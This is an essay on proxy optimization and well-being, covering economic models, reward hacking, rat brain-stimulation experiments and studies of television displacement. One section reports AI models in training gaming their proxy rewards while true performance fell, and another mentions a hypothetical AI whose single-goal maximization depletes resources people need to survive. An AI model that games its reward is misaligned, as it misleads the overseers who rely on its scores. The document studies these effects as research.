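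The four-good life with a budget of 100 satisfies Minimal Balance, since its best state has 5 of each good. Whether it satisfies Actual Balance depends on where it starts. With friendship at 0, the other three goods can reach 5.77 each, for a total of 17.32. A life that starts at (4, 4, 5, 5) has a total of 18, so it satisfies Actual Balance, and it ends at 14.14. A life that starts at (2, 2, 5, 5), with a total of 14, doesn't satisfy it and ends slightly better off. A life that starts at (3, 3, 5, 5), with a total of 16, doesn't satisfy it either but still ends worse off, so Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. Maximizing one good takes the most from people whose lives are already good in many ways.

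Neth also measures the size of the loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best attainable utility minus the final utility, which is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86 in the example. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting utility minus the final utility, which is −0.14 from (2, 2, 5, 5), a slight gain. Finding out the true utility and maximizing that instead would be worth 5.86 units. For somebody unsure which theory of well-being is correct, that is roughly the value of settling the question before optimizing.

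All of these results concern the long run, and Neth quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. The results don't show how quickly the uncounted goods fall.

### Counting every good at the wrong rates

A proxy that counts every good can still lead to low utility if it trades the goods off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies of this kind, which rise with every good but misjudge the exchange rates between them. It proves that when the feasible levels of the goods are bounded, some such proxy is certain to bring utility to $\eta$ or below if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has utility $\eta$ or below.

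On the frontier of the four-good example, the lowest total is 10, where one good has the whole budget. A proxy that counts all four goods always leads to the frontier, so it never wastes anything, but it could still end with a total of 10. The proxy that left out friendship and knowledge ended with 14.14.

This result shows only what can happen, and Cross and colleagues stress that it does not show how likely a bad proxy is. In the example, moderate errors in the weights lower the total only a little. An optimizer that maximizes a weighted sum and gives pleasure twice its proper weight ends with 7.56 units of pleasure and 3.78 of each other good, for a total of 18.90. If it gives pleasure ten times its proper weight, the total is 12.81.

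Small mistakes can do great harm in other settings. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a final goal that gives a large reward $M$, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it also gives $M/20$ at an intermediate goal. Staying there forever now has the higher average reward, because the agent can collect $M/20$ continuously but $M$ only rarely, so it never goes on to the final goal. A person who valued earning money slightly for its own sake could similarly spend a whole career on it.

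Cross and colleagues also considered designers who check that a proxy is close to the true utility in nearly every state. However strict the check, some proxy will pass it and still lead an optimizer to the worst state. They build one by adding a very thin spike to the true utility at its lowest point. They don't consider this proxy natural, and it is hard to see how a person's idea of a good life would contain such a spike.

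### Holding the other goods fixed, or changing the target

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to keep the optimizer from changing the uncounted goods. The proxy is then the utility function with the uncounted goods fixed at their starting levels, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. For example, suppose a life starts at (2, 2, 3, 7) under the budget of 100, with friendship fixed at 3 and knowledge at 7. Pleasure and health rise to 4.58 each, and the total goes from 14 to 19.17. It can't reach 20, because friendship stays too low and knowledge too high. Someone who pursues pleasure but never gives up an evening with friends is using this remedy. The remedy is hard to apply when there are many uncounted goods and nobody has a full list of them.

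The other remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals. This fails if the optimizer is wasteful, because it might destroy a lot of friendship for a tiny gain in pleasure, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* optimizer, which does not disturb any good more than its gains require. They prove that if the proxy counts the goods with the highest sensitivity at the current state, every small step by an efficient optimizer that raises the proxy also raises utility.

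Under the budget of 100, the sensitivity of a good at level $s_i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. At (2, 2, 5, 5) it is 0.25 for pleasure and health and 0.10 for friendship and knowledge, so a proxy that counts pleasure and health is right at that point. At (7, 7, 1, 1), a unit of budget spent on friendship adds seven times as much utility as a unit spent on pleasure, and the proxy should have changed long before. The optimizer must also move slowly enough for people to notice the shift and change the proxy.

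Combining the remedies leads to the best state. At each step the proxy counts only the most sensitive good and the least sensitive good, and the rest stay fixed. Starting from (2, 2, 3, 7), the first step changes pleasure and knowledge until both are 6.60. The second changes pleasure and health until both are 4.87, and the third changes friendship and knowledge until both are 5.12. The total rises from 14 to 18.19, then 19.34, then 19.99.

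Neth objects that knowing the sensitivities requires measuring every good and its effect on utility, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He suggests a less ambitious method, "chill optimization", in which one pursues the best proxy available, stops if things seem to be getting worse, and looks for a better one. This requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving. It won't necessarily find the best state, and it can go wrong if something unrelated is making things worse or if the harm is delayed, as when a person neglects friends for years and notices only when they need one.

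### Teachers and builders

Economists studied a related problem thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could reward measured results. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill students on test material and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students the answers to statewide tests to improve her rating.

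In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort $t_1$ to put into basic skills, which tests measure, and how much effort $t_2$ to put into higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. These efforts have a personal cost $c(t_1, t_2)$. The school pays a fixed amount plus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured results. If the teacher does some of both kinds of work, the best rate of pay is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, c_{12}/c_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(c_{11} - c_{12}^2/c_{22})}.$$

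$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of a little more of each effort, $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the test. The $c$ terms are second derivatives of the personal cost. The important one, $c_{12}$, is positive if effort on one task makes the other more burdensome and negative if it makes the other easier.

Suppose the test has no noise and that $B_1$, $B_2$, $c_{11}$ and $c_{22}$ are all 1. The best rate is then $1 - c_{12}$. It is 1 if the tasks don't affect each other, 0.5 if $c_{12}$ is 0.5, and 0 if $c_{12}$ is 1, which makes the tasks perfect substitutes, so that only total effort matters to the teacher. If $c_{12}$ is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5, so the school should reward the measured task more strongly because the unmeasured one will benefit too. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, can represent both complementarity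 and competition.

Their sharpest result concerns a builder who is remodeling a house. The builder divides time between finishing on schedule, which the owner can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which the owner can't. The builder will work a certain number of hours without extra pay and doesn't mind how to divide them, so even a tiny bonus for punctuality moves all of those hours to finishing on schedule. The unmeasured work falls straight to zero, without the early rise in the four-good example. Since the job is worthless to the owner without that work, the best contract is a fixed wage.

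Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from the electronics industry. Difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a company would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives. Independent representatives typically work under stronger incentives, so the evidence fits their theory, but it doesn't test the teacher or builder cases directly.

They also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the measured tasks can't draw effort away from the others. A person can't divide up their own life this way, because no one else can maintain their friendships for them.

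### Rises and falls in AI training

Developers often train AI systems on an automatic score that stands in for what they want, so this proxy and its target can be tracked separately. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the classic measurements for language models in 2023. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, they found that the gap between the proxy and a more trusted score grew predictably with more optimization, and that retraining the proxy on new human feedback slowed this, with diminishing benefits. In some recent systems, the trusted score rises and then falls. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on the trusted score around step 240, then declined while its proxy score climbed to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), by contrast, a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test cases fell from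 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 as the proxy rose, with no sign of an initial improvement. The robots in *CriticHack* (2026) succeeded at their tasks more often while one kind of failure grew, so a test that looks only for a decline in overall success would miss the problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery as further possibilities, and notes that a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount does no harm, because it ranks everything correctly. These curves don't establish that a shared budget causes the gap between proxy and target. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a proxy that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which is a mistake in the measure and needn't involve any shortage of resources.

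### What the common budget assumes

The model's trade-off comes from the assumption that $C$ rises with every good, so more of one good never frees up budget for another. Once the budget is used up, more of one good must mean less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same assumption to prove a less obvious result, that an uncounted good cannot settle above its floor.

It fails for the ten-hour person whose friendship also added half its own level to pleasure. For that person, $P$ units of pleasure and $F$ of friendship take $(P - F/2)^2 + F^2$ hours, which rises with friendship only if $F$ is more than 0.4 times $P$. Below that level, more friendship *reduces* the hours needed for the same pleasure, so cutting friendship frees no hours and the proof of Theorem 1 no longer works. Friendship therefore stopped falling at 1.41. Models in which one good secures another depart from a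 common budget in the same way.

The optimizer must also be able to change the goods separately. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which applies the theorem to economic growth, considers a powerful AI system that maximizes one part of human consumption and ignores another that people need to survive, such as fresh water or breathable air. The system reduces the ignored part to its minimum, and people die out once it drops below what they need to live. But if separating the two parts requires a technology that doesn't exist yet, nothing is lost until somebody invents it. The biology teacher's choir evenings give her both pleasure and friendship, so as long as she has no easier source of pleasure, pursuing pleasure will keep her among her friends. A drug or an electrode that produced pleasure alone would remove that protection.

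## Rats and patients who could stimulate their own brains

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, reported that rats would press a lever to send a small electric current into their own brains. Researchers call this *intracranial self-stimulation*, and the current's rewarding effect *brain stimulation reward*. Self-stimulation is the closest real equivalent to a device that supplies one good at the touch of a button. Later experimenters made rats choose between the current and food, and doctors have described a few patients who could switch on their own electrodes. Some of these animals and people neglected almost everything else, while others carried on much as before.

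### The discovery

Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, describes how the discovery came about by accident. Olds wanted to put electrodes in a part of the midbrain, but he had little practice at the surgery, and in his first rat the electrode ended up far forward of its target. He tested the rat on a table top, turning on the current whenever it went to a particular place, such as a corner. The more often he did this, the more often the rat came back. When he picked a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one. Olds and Milner needed a test that psychologists who studied learning would accept, so Milner built a box with a bar that the rats could press to turn on the current themselves.

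According to Norgren, psychologists at the time equated reinforcement, meaning whatever makes an animal repeat an action, with reward, and reward with pleasure. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (Olds, 1956) brought the idea to readers of *Scientific American*, though the experiments had measured only what the rats did.

### How hard the rats would work

The effect of stimulation depends on where the electrode is. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes an early attempt to sample the rat's midbrain and forebrain at random with 76 electrodes. At 36 points the rats stimulated themselves repeatedly, at 11 they avoided the current, and at the other 29 it had no effect on motivation. After exploring the box, a rat whose bar did nothing pressed it about five times an hour or less. Rats with electrodes near the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps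 regulate hunger and thirst, often pressed about 5,000 times an hour. The highest rates, around 7,000, came from electrodes in the midbrain, and the lowest, around 200, from the front of the forebrain.

To measure the strength of the drive, Olds used a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross the grid to get three more at the other. The shocks to its feet grew stronger until it stopped crossing. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal. In some cases, Olds wrote, the drive seemed at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

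He also looked at whether the rats ever had enough. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and went back to pressing at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, a part of the forebrain, pressed only 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or the whole day, which left most of the day free for eating and sleeping.

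### Food or stimulation

In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) let 14 rats press a bar for food during only one hour a day, then offered them brain stimulation in that same hour. All four rats with septal electrodes kept their weight. The other ten had electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibers that runs through the hypothalamus. Four of those also kept their weight, but the remaining six almost ignored the food, spent most of the hour stimulating themselves, and starved.

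The six rats that starved had electrodes well inside the bundle, while the four survivors had electrodes farther to the side. The schedule and food were the same, so this small difference in where the wire ended is the most likely reason that some rats showed a complete trade-off between stimulation and health and others showed no visible trade-off. The six rats are the clearest real case of an uncounted good falling to its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts for an optimizer that maximizes only one thing.

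Spies published a similar experiment in the same year, in which rats that were short of food often chose stimulation over eating.

### How much of the neglect came from the schedule

Routtenberg and Lindy's rats could eat or stimulate themselves for only one hour a day, so they had little time to eat without giving up stimulation. Suppose a rat needs 20 minutes a day at the food bar to keep its weight. If it has one hour at the levers, eating takes a third of the time it could spend stimulating itself. If it has all 24 hours, eating takes about 1.4%, and it may not reduce stimulation at all, because the rat has to rest from pressing anyway.

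Hunger may also have made the lever more attractive. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat that ate when its lateral hypothalamus was stimulated also pressed at high rates to stimulate the same spot, and that depriving rats of food often greatly increased their pressing. If the same happened in Routtenberg and Lindy's rats, short rations made both the lever and food more attractive to them.

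Restricted feeding can be dangerous even without an electrode. An answer on Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about popular claims, quotes a summary of experiments from the 1950s and early 1960s in which researchers limited rats' food and gave them running wheels, and a surprisingly large proportion of the rats died. The feeding schedule probably contributed to the deaths by leaving the rats little chance to replace the energy they used running, so the deaths are not good evidence that rats find running pleasant enough to die for.

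In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) gave a rat continuous access to food and brain stimulation for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day and 840,000 in all. The experimenters ended the test and saw no sign that the rat would have stopped on its own. It must have eaten and drunk during the test, because no rat could keep this up for 20 days otherwise. Constant access therefore need not kill a rat, but one animal isn't enough to tell how often it does.

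Hungry rats don't always choose brain stimulation over food. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017), rats on restricted food chose between sugar pellets and stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle. The rats either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference, even though the same kind of stimulation, tested separately, got them to engage with the task more than sugar did.

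*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) doesn't refute the old idea that rats will take stimulation over food until they starve, though the researchers say it does. They stimulated the medial forebrain bundle on both sides of rats' brains continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, stabilized within one to three weeks, and then gained weight steadily while the current was still on. But they never had to choose between stimulation and food, because a machine delivered the current and it took none of their time. The study does suggest that the current by itself does little lasting harm to appetite, which makes it more likely that Routtenberg and Lindy's six rats starved because of how they spent their hour.

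The schedule can't be the whole explanation, though, because all 14 rats had the same schedule and eight of them managed it. Some rewards also kill animals that have unlimited access to them. Bozarth and Wise (1985) let rats inject themselves with drugs at any time over 30 days, and 36% of those taking heroin and 90% of those taking cocaine died. Drugs can poison an animal directly as well as keep it from eating, so these deaths are only a loose guide to what an electrode would do.

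Six of 14 rats starved when they could press a lever to stimulate their own brains. Those six had electrodes in one particular tract and only one hour a day to both eat and press the lever, so the result doesn't support the popular claim that any rat with a lever wired to its "pleasure center" will press until it starves. Olds and Milner's rats didn't starve, which led the person who raised the question on Skeptics Stack Exchange to suspect that no rat ever had.

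### Patients with electrodes

The human evidence comes from a few patients whose illnesses had already led to surgery, because doctors don't put electrodes in people's brains just to study what they neglect. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), the psychiatrist Robert Heath described the first two in the early 1960s, each of whom had several electrodes. One of them could choose among buttons connected to different sites, and the one he pressed most often was not the one he found most pleasant. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing it in the hope that he would.

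Heath's best-known subject is a patient he called B-19, whom he studied in 1972. B-19 was 24, had temporal lobe epilepsy, and had been in and out of hospital with chronic suicidal depression. He was gay, and Heath used the stimulation to try to get him to have sex with a female prostitute. The study is now infamous as an attempt at conversion therapy. B-19 said the current made him feel pleasure, alertness and warmth. He protested each time the experimenters took the control unit away and pleaded to press it a few more times. Because they took it away, the case doesn't show what he would have given up to keep it.

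*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who did keep the control for her stimulator. To treat chronic pain, her doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus, a region deep in the brain that relays sensation. She soon noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. Turning the current up to 75% of its maximum and leaving it on heightened the pleasure, and she often added short bursts at full strength. The stimulation aroused her strongly, but these bursts never led to orgasm.

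At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the tip of the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. She continued despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. During stimulation she lost strength and feeling on the left side of her body, and her verbal abilities got worse, although her grasp of spatial patterns improved. Over the last two years that the doctors describe, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, drank water excessively, and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break.

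Her case complements the rat experiments because nobody limited her to an hour a day. She could have seen her family and still had most of her waking hours for the dial. The spare time that seems to have protected Valenstein and Beer's rat didn't protect her. Besides taking up her time, the stimulation and its after-effects left her less able to do anything else. Unlike a user of Nozick's experience machine, she went on living among the people she was neglecting and could see what was happening.

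The case is still weak evidence about people in general. Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant* adds that she had been in pain for more than ten years after an injury, was an alcoholic, and had sometimes taken more opioid painkillers than her doctors prescribed. Other patients with similar electrodes might have found the sensations easy to resist. Doctors also publish single cases because they are striking, so a published case doesn't show how often this happens. Mind Hacks mentions a milder case from 2005, in which a man with an electrode for Parkinson's disease grew quite fond of the "morphine like" sensation he got from switching it on and off.

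### Wanting and liking

Olds assumed that a rat pressing a lever 5,000 times an hour must be enjoying itself. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that this doesn't follow, because the brain has one system that makes rewards feel good and another that makes animals pursue them. He calls the first "liking" and the second "wanting", using quotation marks to distinguish them from the everyday words.

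Researchers can measure how much a rat likes a taste by dripping sugar solution into its mouth and counting the rhythmic tongue movements that sweet tastes produce. Because the rat does nothing to obtain the sugar, the count doesn't depend on how hard the rat would work for it. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* (2024) reports that destroying the midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger long thought to produce pleasure, doesn't reduce these liking reactions. It concludes that when dopamine or stimulation of the hypothalamus makes an animal seek a reward, this reflects wanting and not necessarily pleasure. In an experiment that Berridge and Elliot Valenstein published in 1991, stimulating the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat more without increasing their liking reactions to sweet food.

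According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, in which Berridge summarizes his research, liking depends on a small and easily disrupted circuit with a few "hedonic hotspots", while wanting depends on large, robust systems that include the dopamine pathways. Berridge suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. The difference in size may also explain why an electrode can so easily produce compulsive pressing, since a wire placed without much precision is far more likely to reach a large system than a few tiny hotspots.

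Animals will work for some stimulation that is hard to describe as a pleasure. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), mice that had as much food as they wanted still pressed a lever that switched on the neurons that normally make them hungry. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption* (2024), rats licked an empty bottle because each bout of licking earned stimulation of part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The animals might have enjoyed this, and the researchers who studied the hunger neurons thought that these neurons carry a positive signal, which makes food more attractive. But pressing and licking can't show enjoyment by themselves, and Heath's patient could explain that he was pressing because he was trying to recall a memory.

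Brain stimulation may sometimes be pleasant, even though wanting and liking are distinct. B-19 and Portenoy's patient both said they felt pleasure. Liking and wanting usually rise together, and a current that spreads to neighboring cells can raise both. Nobody knows how much pleasure the rats felt when they pressed the lever.

### Mice that accept shocks

Electric current activates every kind of cell near the tip of the wire. Since the 2000s researchers have had a more selective method, *optogenetics*, in which they use a virus to make one type of neuron sensitive to light and then switch those neurons on with a laser through an optical fiber. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice learned to press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons. Mice working for food slow down as they get full,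 but these mice did not slow down.

Much of the recent work tests whether animals will keep seeking a reward despite unpleasant consequences. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained mice for 11 days to trigger laser stimulation of their dopamine neurons by poking their noses into a hole. For the next three days, every third stimulation came with a half-second shock to the feet. Some mice soon cut back, but 6 of 20 in one batch and 12 of 24 in another kept seeking the stimulation.

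The persistent mice did not seem to want the laser more than the other mice did. Yang and colleagues measured motivation by raising the number of pokes needed for each stimulation, from 1 to as many as 603, and recording when each mouse gave up. The two groups gave up at similar points. They also took similar times to react to a hot plate, so the persistent mice were apparently no less sensitive to pain. However, the persistent mice had already been collecting more stimulation during training.

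Yang and colleagues traced the difference partly to the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that responds to threats. When they suppressed its activity in one batch, the number of persistent mice rose from 6 to 16 out of 20. When they boosted it in the other batch, the number fell from 12 to 7 out of 24. The mice had received three more days of shocks by the second count, and getting used to them might explain some of the rise, but it can't explain the fall. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, also found that only a fraction of mice went on taking cocaine when they risked a shock.

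These results suggest that Routtenberg and Lindy's rats may have differed for reasons other than the position of the wire. Two animals can want a reward equally and still differ in what they will endure or give up to get it. But the deterrent in Yang and colleagues' experiment was pain. The mice did not have to give up food or sleep to get the laser, because they had free access to food in their cages and the sessions lasted an hour a day.

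### Whether the animals were maximizing anything

Stein and Ray (1959) let rats control the strength of the current stimulating their brains. Pressing either lever delivered a burst of current, but one lever made the next burst slightly stronger and the other made it slightly weaker. Two rats, tested for four and six hours, switched between levers to keep the current within a fairly narrow range, whereas an animal that wanted as much stimulation as possible should take the strongest current it can get. Rossi and colleagues found something similar with frequency in mice. When they changed the number of presses needed for each stimulation, the mice changed their rate of pressing to match, as if trying to keep stimulation at a steady rate.

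This could mean that the animals were aiming for enough stimulation rather than the most, or that a moderate current was the most rewarding. Olds had found that in the middle of the hypothalamus, pressing slowed for a while as he raised the current, because the stronger current reached nearby cells whose stimulation is punishing. A rat that stays at a moderate level might therefore be getting as much net reward as it can. Portenoy's patient, who tampered with her device to get more stimulation, had clearly not found such a level.

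The six rats that starved weren't maximizing stimulation over their lives either. They behaved as if only the next few presses counted. Suppose that a rat presses 5,000 times in its daily hour, eats nothing, and dies after ten days, having pressed 50,000 times. A rat that spends 20 minutes of each hour eating presses only about 3,300 times a day, but it catches up after 15 days and has pressed 1.2 million times by the end of a year. Health and stimulation compete within the hour, but over the year a rat has to stay healthy to keep pressing, so any plan for getting the most stimulation in the long run would include enough food to stay alive.

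Hedonists add up pleasure over a whole life, so they can't regard these rats as successes. If the current mostly produced wanting, the rats gave up their health for very little pleasure. If it produced a great deal of pleasure, they still lost the pleasure they would have had by living longer. The experiments therefore show that an animal can pursue a reward that may not be pleasure at the expense of its health, but they don't show that maximizing pleasure destroys health.

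Desire theorists have to decide whether wanting in Berridge's sense is a desire. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains how he and Terry Robinson distinguished it from ordinary wanting. Ordinary wanting has a goal a person could state, such as "I desire that my friend recover". "Wanting" is a craving that cues for a reward can set off, and its strength depends on what the animal has learned and the state of its dopamine system. If only desires with a stated goal count, the rats had none, and their pressing satisfied nothing that matters for well-being. If every craving counts according to its strength, a rat at the lever satisfied thousands of strong desires every hour, and its life went very well until it died. The rat resembles Parfit's addict with his daily injection, except that the addict could satisfy his desire without giving up anything else.

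Portenoy's patient had both kinds of desire, and they conflicted. She craved the stimulation but also asked other people to keep it from her. A summative theorist could count each satisfied craving and conclude that the stimulator improved her life. A global theorist would ask which life she preferred as a whole. The best evidence of that preference is that she begged for limits, although she always took the request back.

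## Television and the hours it takes from other activities

The rats that starved had one hour a day to eat and stimulate themselves, whereas people have 24. In 2004 the average American spent nearly five hours a day with a television on, and the average European nearly four, according to *Does Watching TV Make Us Happy?* (Frey, Benesch and Stutzer, 2006). *Displacement* is the loss of one activity because another takes up its hours. Television is useful for studying displacement because broadcasts reached some places earlier than others, often for reasons unrelated to the people living there, so researchers could compare similar places with more and less television.

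### Where an added hour comes from

An added hour of television has to replace an hour of something else, unless the viewer does both at once. Let $s_j$ be the share of the added hour that comes from activity $j$. Choose one good, such as knowledge, and let $b_j$ be the amount of it that the last hour of activity $j$ supplies. The good then changes by

$$\Delta B = b_{TV} - \sum_j s_j b_j.$$

If an hour of television replaces a close substitute such as radio or the cinema, the viewer gets about as much of each good as before. If it replaces sleep, exercise or time with friends, the viewer may gain pleasure but lose health or friendship.

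In 1959 Schramm, Lyle and Parker surveyed children in two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) reports that first-graders in the town with television watched for 100 minutes a day. They spent less time on four kinds of activity than children in the other town.

| Activity | Fewer minutes a day |
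|---|---|
| Radio | 35 |
| Play | 33 |
| Reading and films | 20 |
| Sleep | 13 |

The reductions add up to 101 minutes, almost exactly the time spent watching television. A little over half came from other media. Sixth-graders also did 15 fewer minutes of homework.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child gains 2 units of knowledge from an hour of television, 1 from an hour of radio or play, 4 from an hour of reading or films, and none from an hour of sleep. If television displaces these activities in the shares shown in the table, an added hour of it raises knowledge by about 0.5 units. For a child whose parents teach during play, so that an hour of play is worth 4 units, the same program displacing the same minutes lowers knowledge by about 0.4 units.

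An earlier survey, Maccoby (1951), found that television replaced less of the time children spent on other media. It matched Boston children with and without television by age, sex and social class. Those with television spent about an hour and a half more a day on all media combined, went to bed almost half an hour later, and did less homework and active play. This comparison is weaker than one between places with and without a signal, because families that bought a set early may have differed in other ways.

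Television can also fill new free time. By the figures Frey and colleagues cite, American adults' leisure rose from 34.8 hours a week in 1965 to 41 in 1995, and television took up 6 of the 6.2 added hours. The rest of their leisure stayed at about 25 hours in total, though it might have grown if television hadn't absorbed the new hours. Viewers also do other things while the set is on, giving it their full attention for only about 70% of viewing time, so an hour of television displaces less than an hour of other activities.

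### Putnam's claim and a town without television

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam documented a decline in Americans' participation in organized groups and argued that television was a major cause. He acknowledged that there was little causal evidence for this. The economist Olken wrote in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009) that Putnam's causal evidence came from a single study, a 1986 book edited by Tannis MacBeth Williams on three isolated Canadian communities.

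One of the three, known by the pseudonym Notel, had no television until the 1970s. McMillen's *The Town Without Television*, a comic about the research, explains that the team studied the residents just before broadcasts began and again afterwards. Comparing people with their own earlier selves improves on Maccoby's method because it removes any fixed difference between viewers and non-viewers. But only one town went from no television to some, so any other change there in the same years would look like an effect of television. Testing Putnam's claim about a whole country required evidence from more places.

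Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used the fact that television reached different parts of the United States in different years, and found that its arrival significantly reduced turnout. Fewer hours for politics can't be the whole explanation, because Bühler found that television reduced turnout only in districts with public television, and an hour of private television takes just as much time from other activities. Politicians from districts with private television were also more likely to speak up for their constituents in parliament, which suggests that programs with relevant local content kept voters interested.

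### Television reception and village groups in Java

Olken's study is the best test of whether television draws people away from each other. He surveyed more than 600 villages in East and Central Java, where mountains block signals to some villages while their neighbors get good reception. After he dropped two of the 155 subdistricts as outliers, reception within a district had no clear relation to the clubs, mosques and schools that villages had in 1990, before private television. Differences in community life are therefore unlikely to have caused the differences in viewing.

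For each extra channel, people spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, on top of an average of three hours. Half of the increase was radio, probably because places that receive one signal well tend to receive the other. Villages also had about 7% fewer social groups for each extra channel, and the typical adult took part in about 4% fewer types of group over three months. There were 14% fewer groups that ran a savings club, in which members pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it. Religious groups, mostly for studying the Koran, showed no clear decline. Visits to friends and neighbors also seemed to fall slightly, so they didn't make up for the lost meetings.

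Attending fewer meetings accounts for only a small part of the added media time. Fourteen minutes a day is about 21 hours over three months. In Olken's household survey, an extra channel was associated with about one fewer meeting per person in that period, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. If a meeting lasts two hours, that is about a tenth of the added time. Olken didn't measure where most of the rest came from, and some of it may not have displaced anything, because people can listen to the radio while they work.

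Trust also fell. On average, 25% of villagers said that people in general can be trusted, and each extra channel lowered that share by 3.6 percentage points. Olken takes this as a sign that television changed villagers' attitudes as well as how they spent their time. But the lost hours could still be the cause if villagers trust each other less because they meet less often.

Olken checked his results against the spread of private television across rural Indonesia after 1993. Each added channel lowered the share of people who took part in any social group by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 54%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on village heads' reports of which channels their villages could receive. When Olken used those reports for the Javanese villages, they predicted neither viewing time nor the number of groups.

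Putnam had also argued, in a 1993 book on Italy, that weaker community ties lead to worse government. Olken could test this because all of the Javanese villages were building roads with public money. Attendance at the meetings that oversaw the projects was about 3% lower for each extra television channel, but just as many people spoke and no more money went missing. On this evidence, the villagers spent less time together but were not governed any worse.

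### Television before school and test scores at 12 to 18

Parents and pediatricians have worried more about television's effect on knowledge than on any other good. Simple correlations can't show whether viewing reduces knowledge. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that in one set of American data, the link between viewing and test scores is positive if researchers control for family background but not wealth, and negative if they control for wealth but not background.

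Their own method relies on some American cities getting television years after others, because the federal agency that licensed stations issued no new licenses from 1948 to 1952 while it sorted out interference between them. In 1965 a national survey tested more than 300,000 students in grades 6, 9 and 12. In a city where broadcasts began in 1954, the sixth-graders had grown up with television, while the twelfth-graders got it at about the age of six. In a city that had television from 1948, all three grades had it throughout childhood. If early viewing does lasting harm, the twelfth-graders in the late city should do unusually well compared with younger students there.

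Gentzkow and Shapiro's best estimate is that each extra year of television before school raised adolescent test scores by 0.02 standard deviations. Reading and general knowledge scores rose the most, by 0.06 and 0.07 for each year of television, though these gains were borderline statistically significant. They could rule out average harm greater than about 0.03 per year, or about 0.15 over the five years from age two to six. By comparison, an intensive two-year preschool program for poor children raised scores at age 14 by about half a standard deviation.

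The gain varied between families, as in the invented example above. It was about 0.04 a year for children whose mothers hadn't finished high school and 0.01 for the others. Among the tenth of children whose parents probably read to them least, it was about 0.09. Among the tenth whose parents probably read to them most, the estimate was slightly negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Television seems to have taught children something when it replaced activities they learned little from, and less or nothing when it replaced a parent reading to them.

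These results cover the programs of the 1950s and what children knew years later. They don't show what the same children lost in sleep or play, or what viewing does to children already at school.

### Heavy viewers and weak self-control

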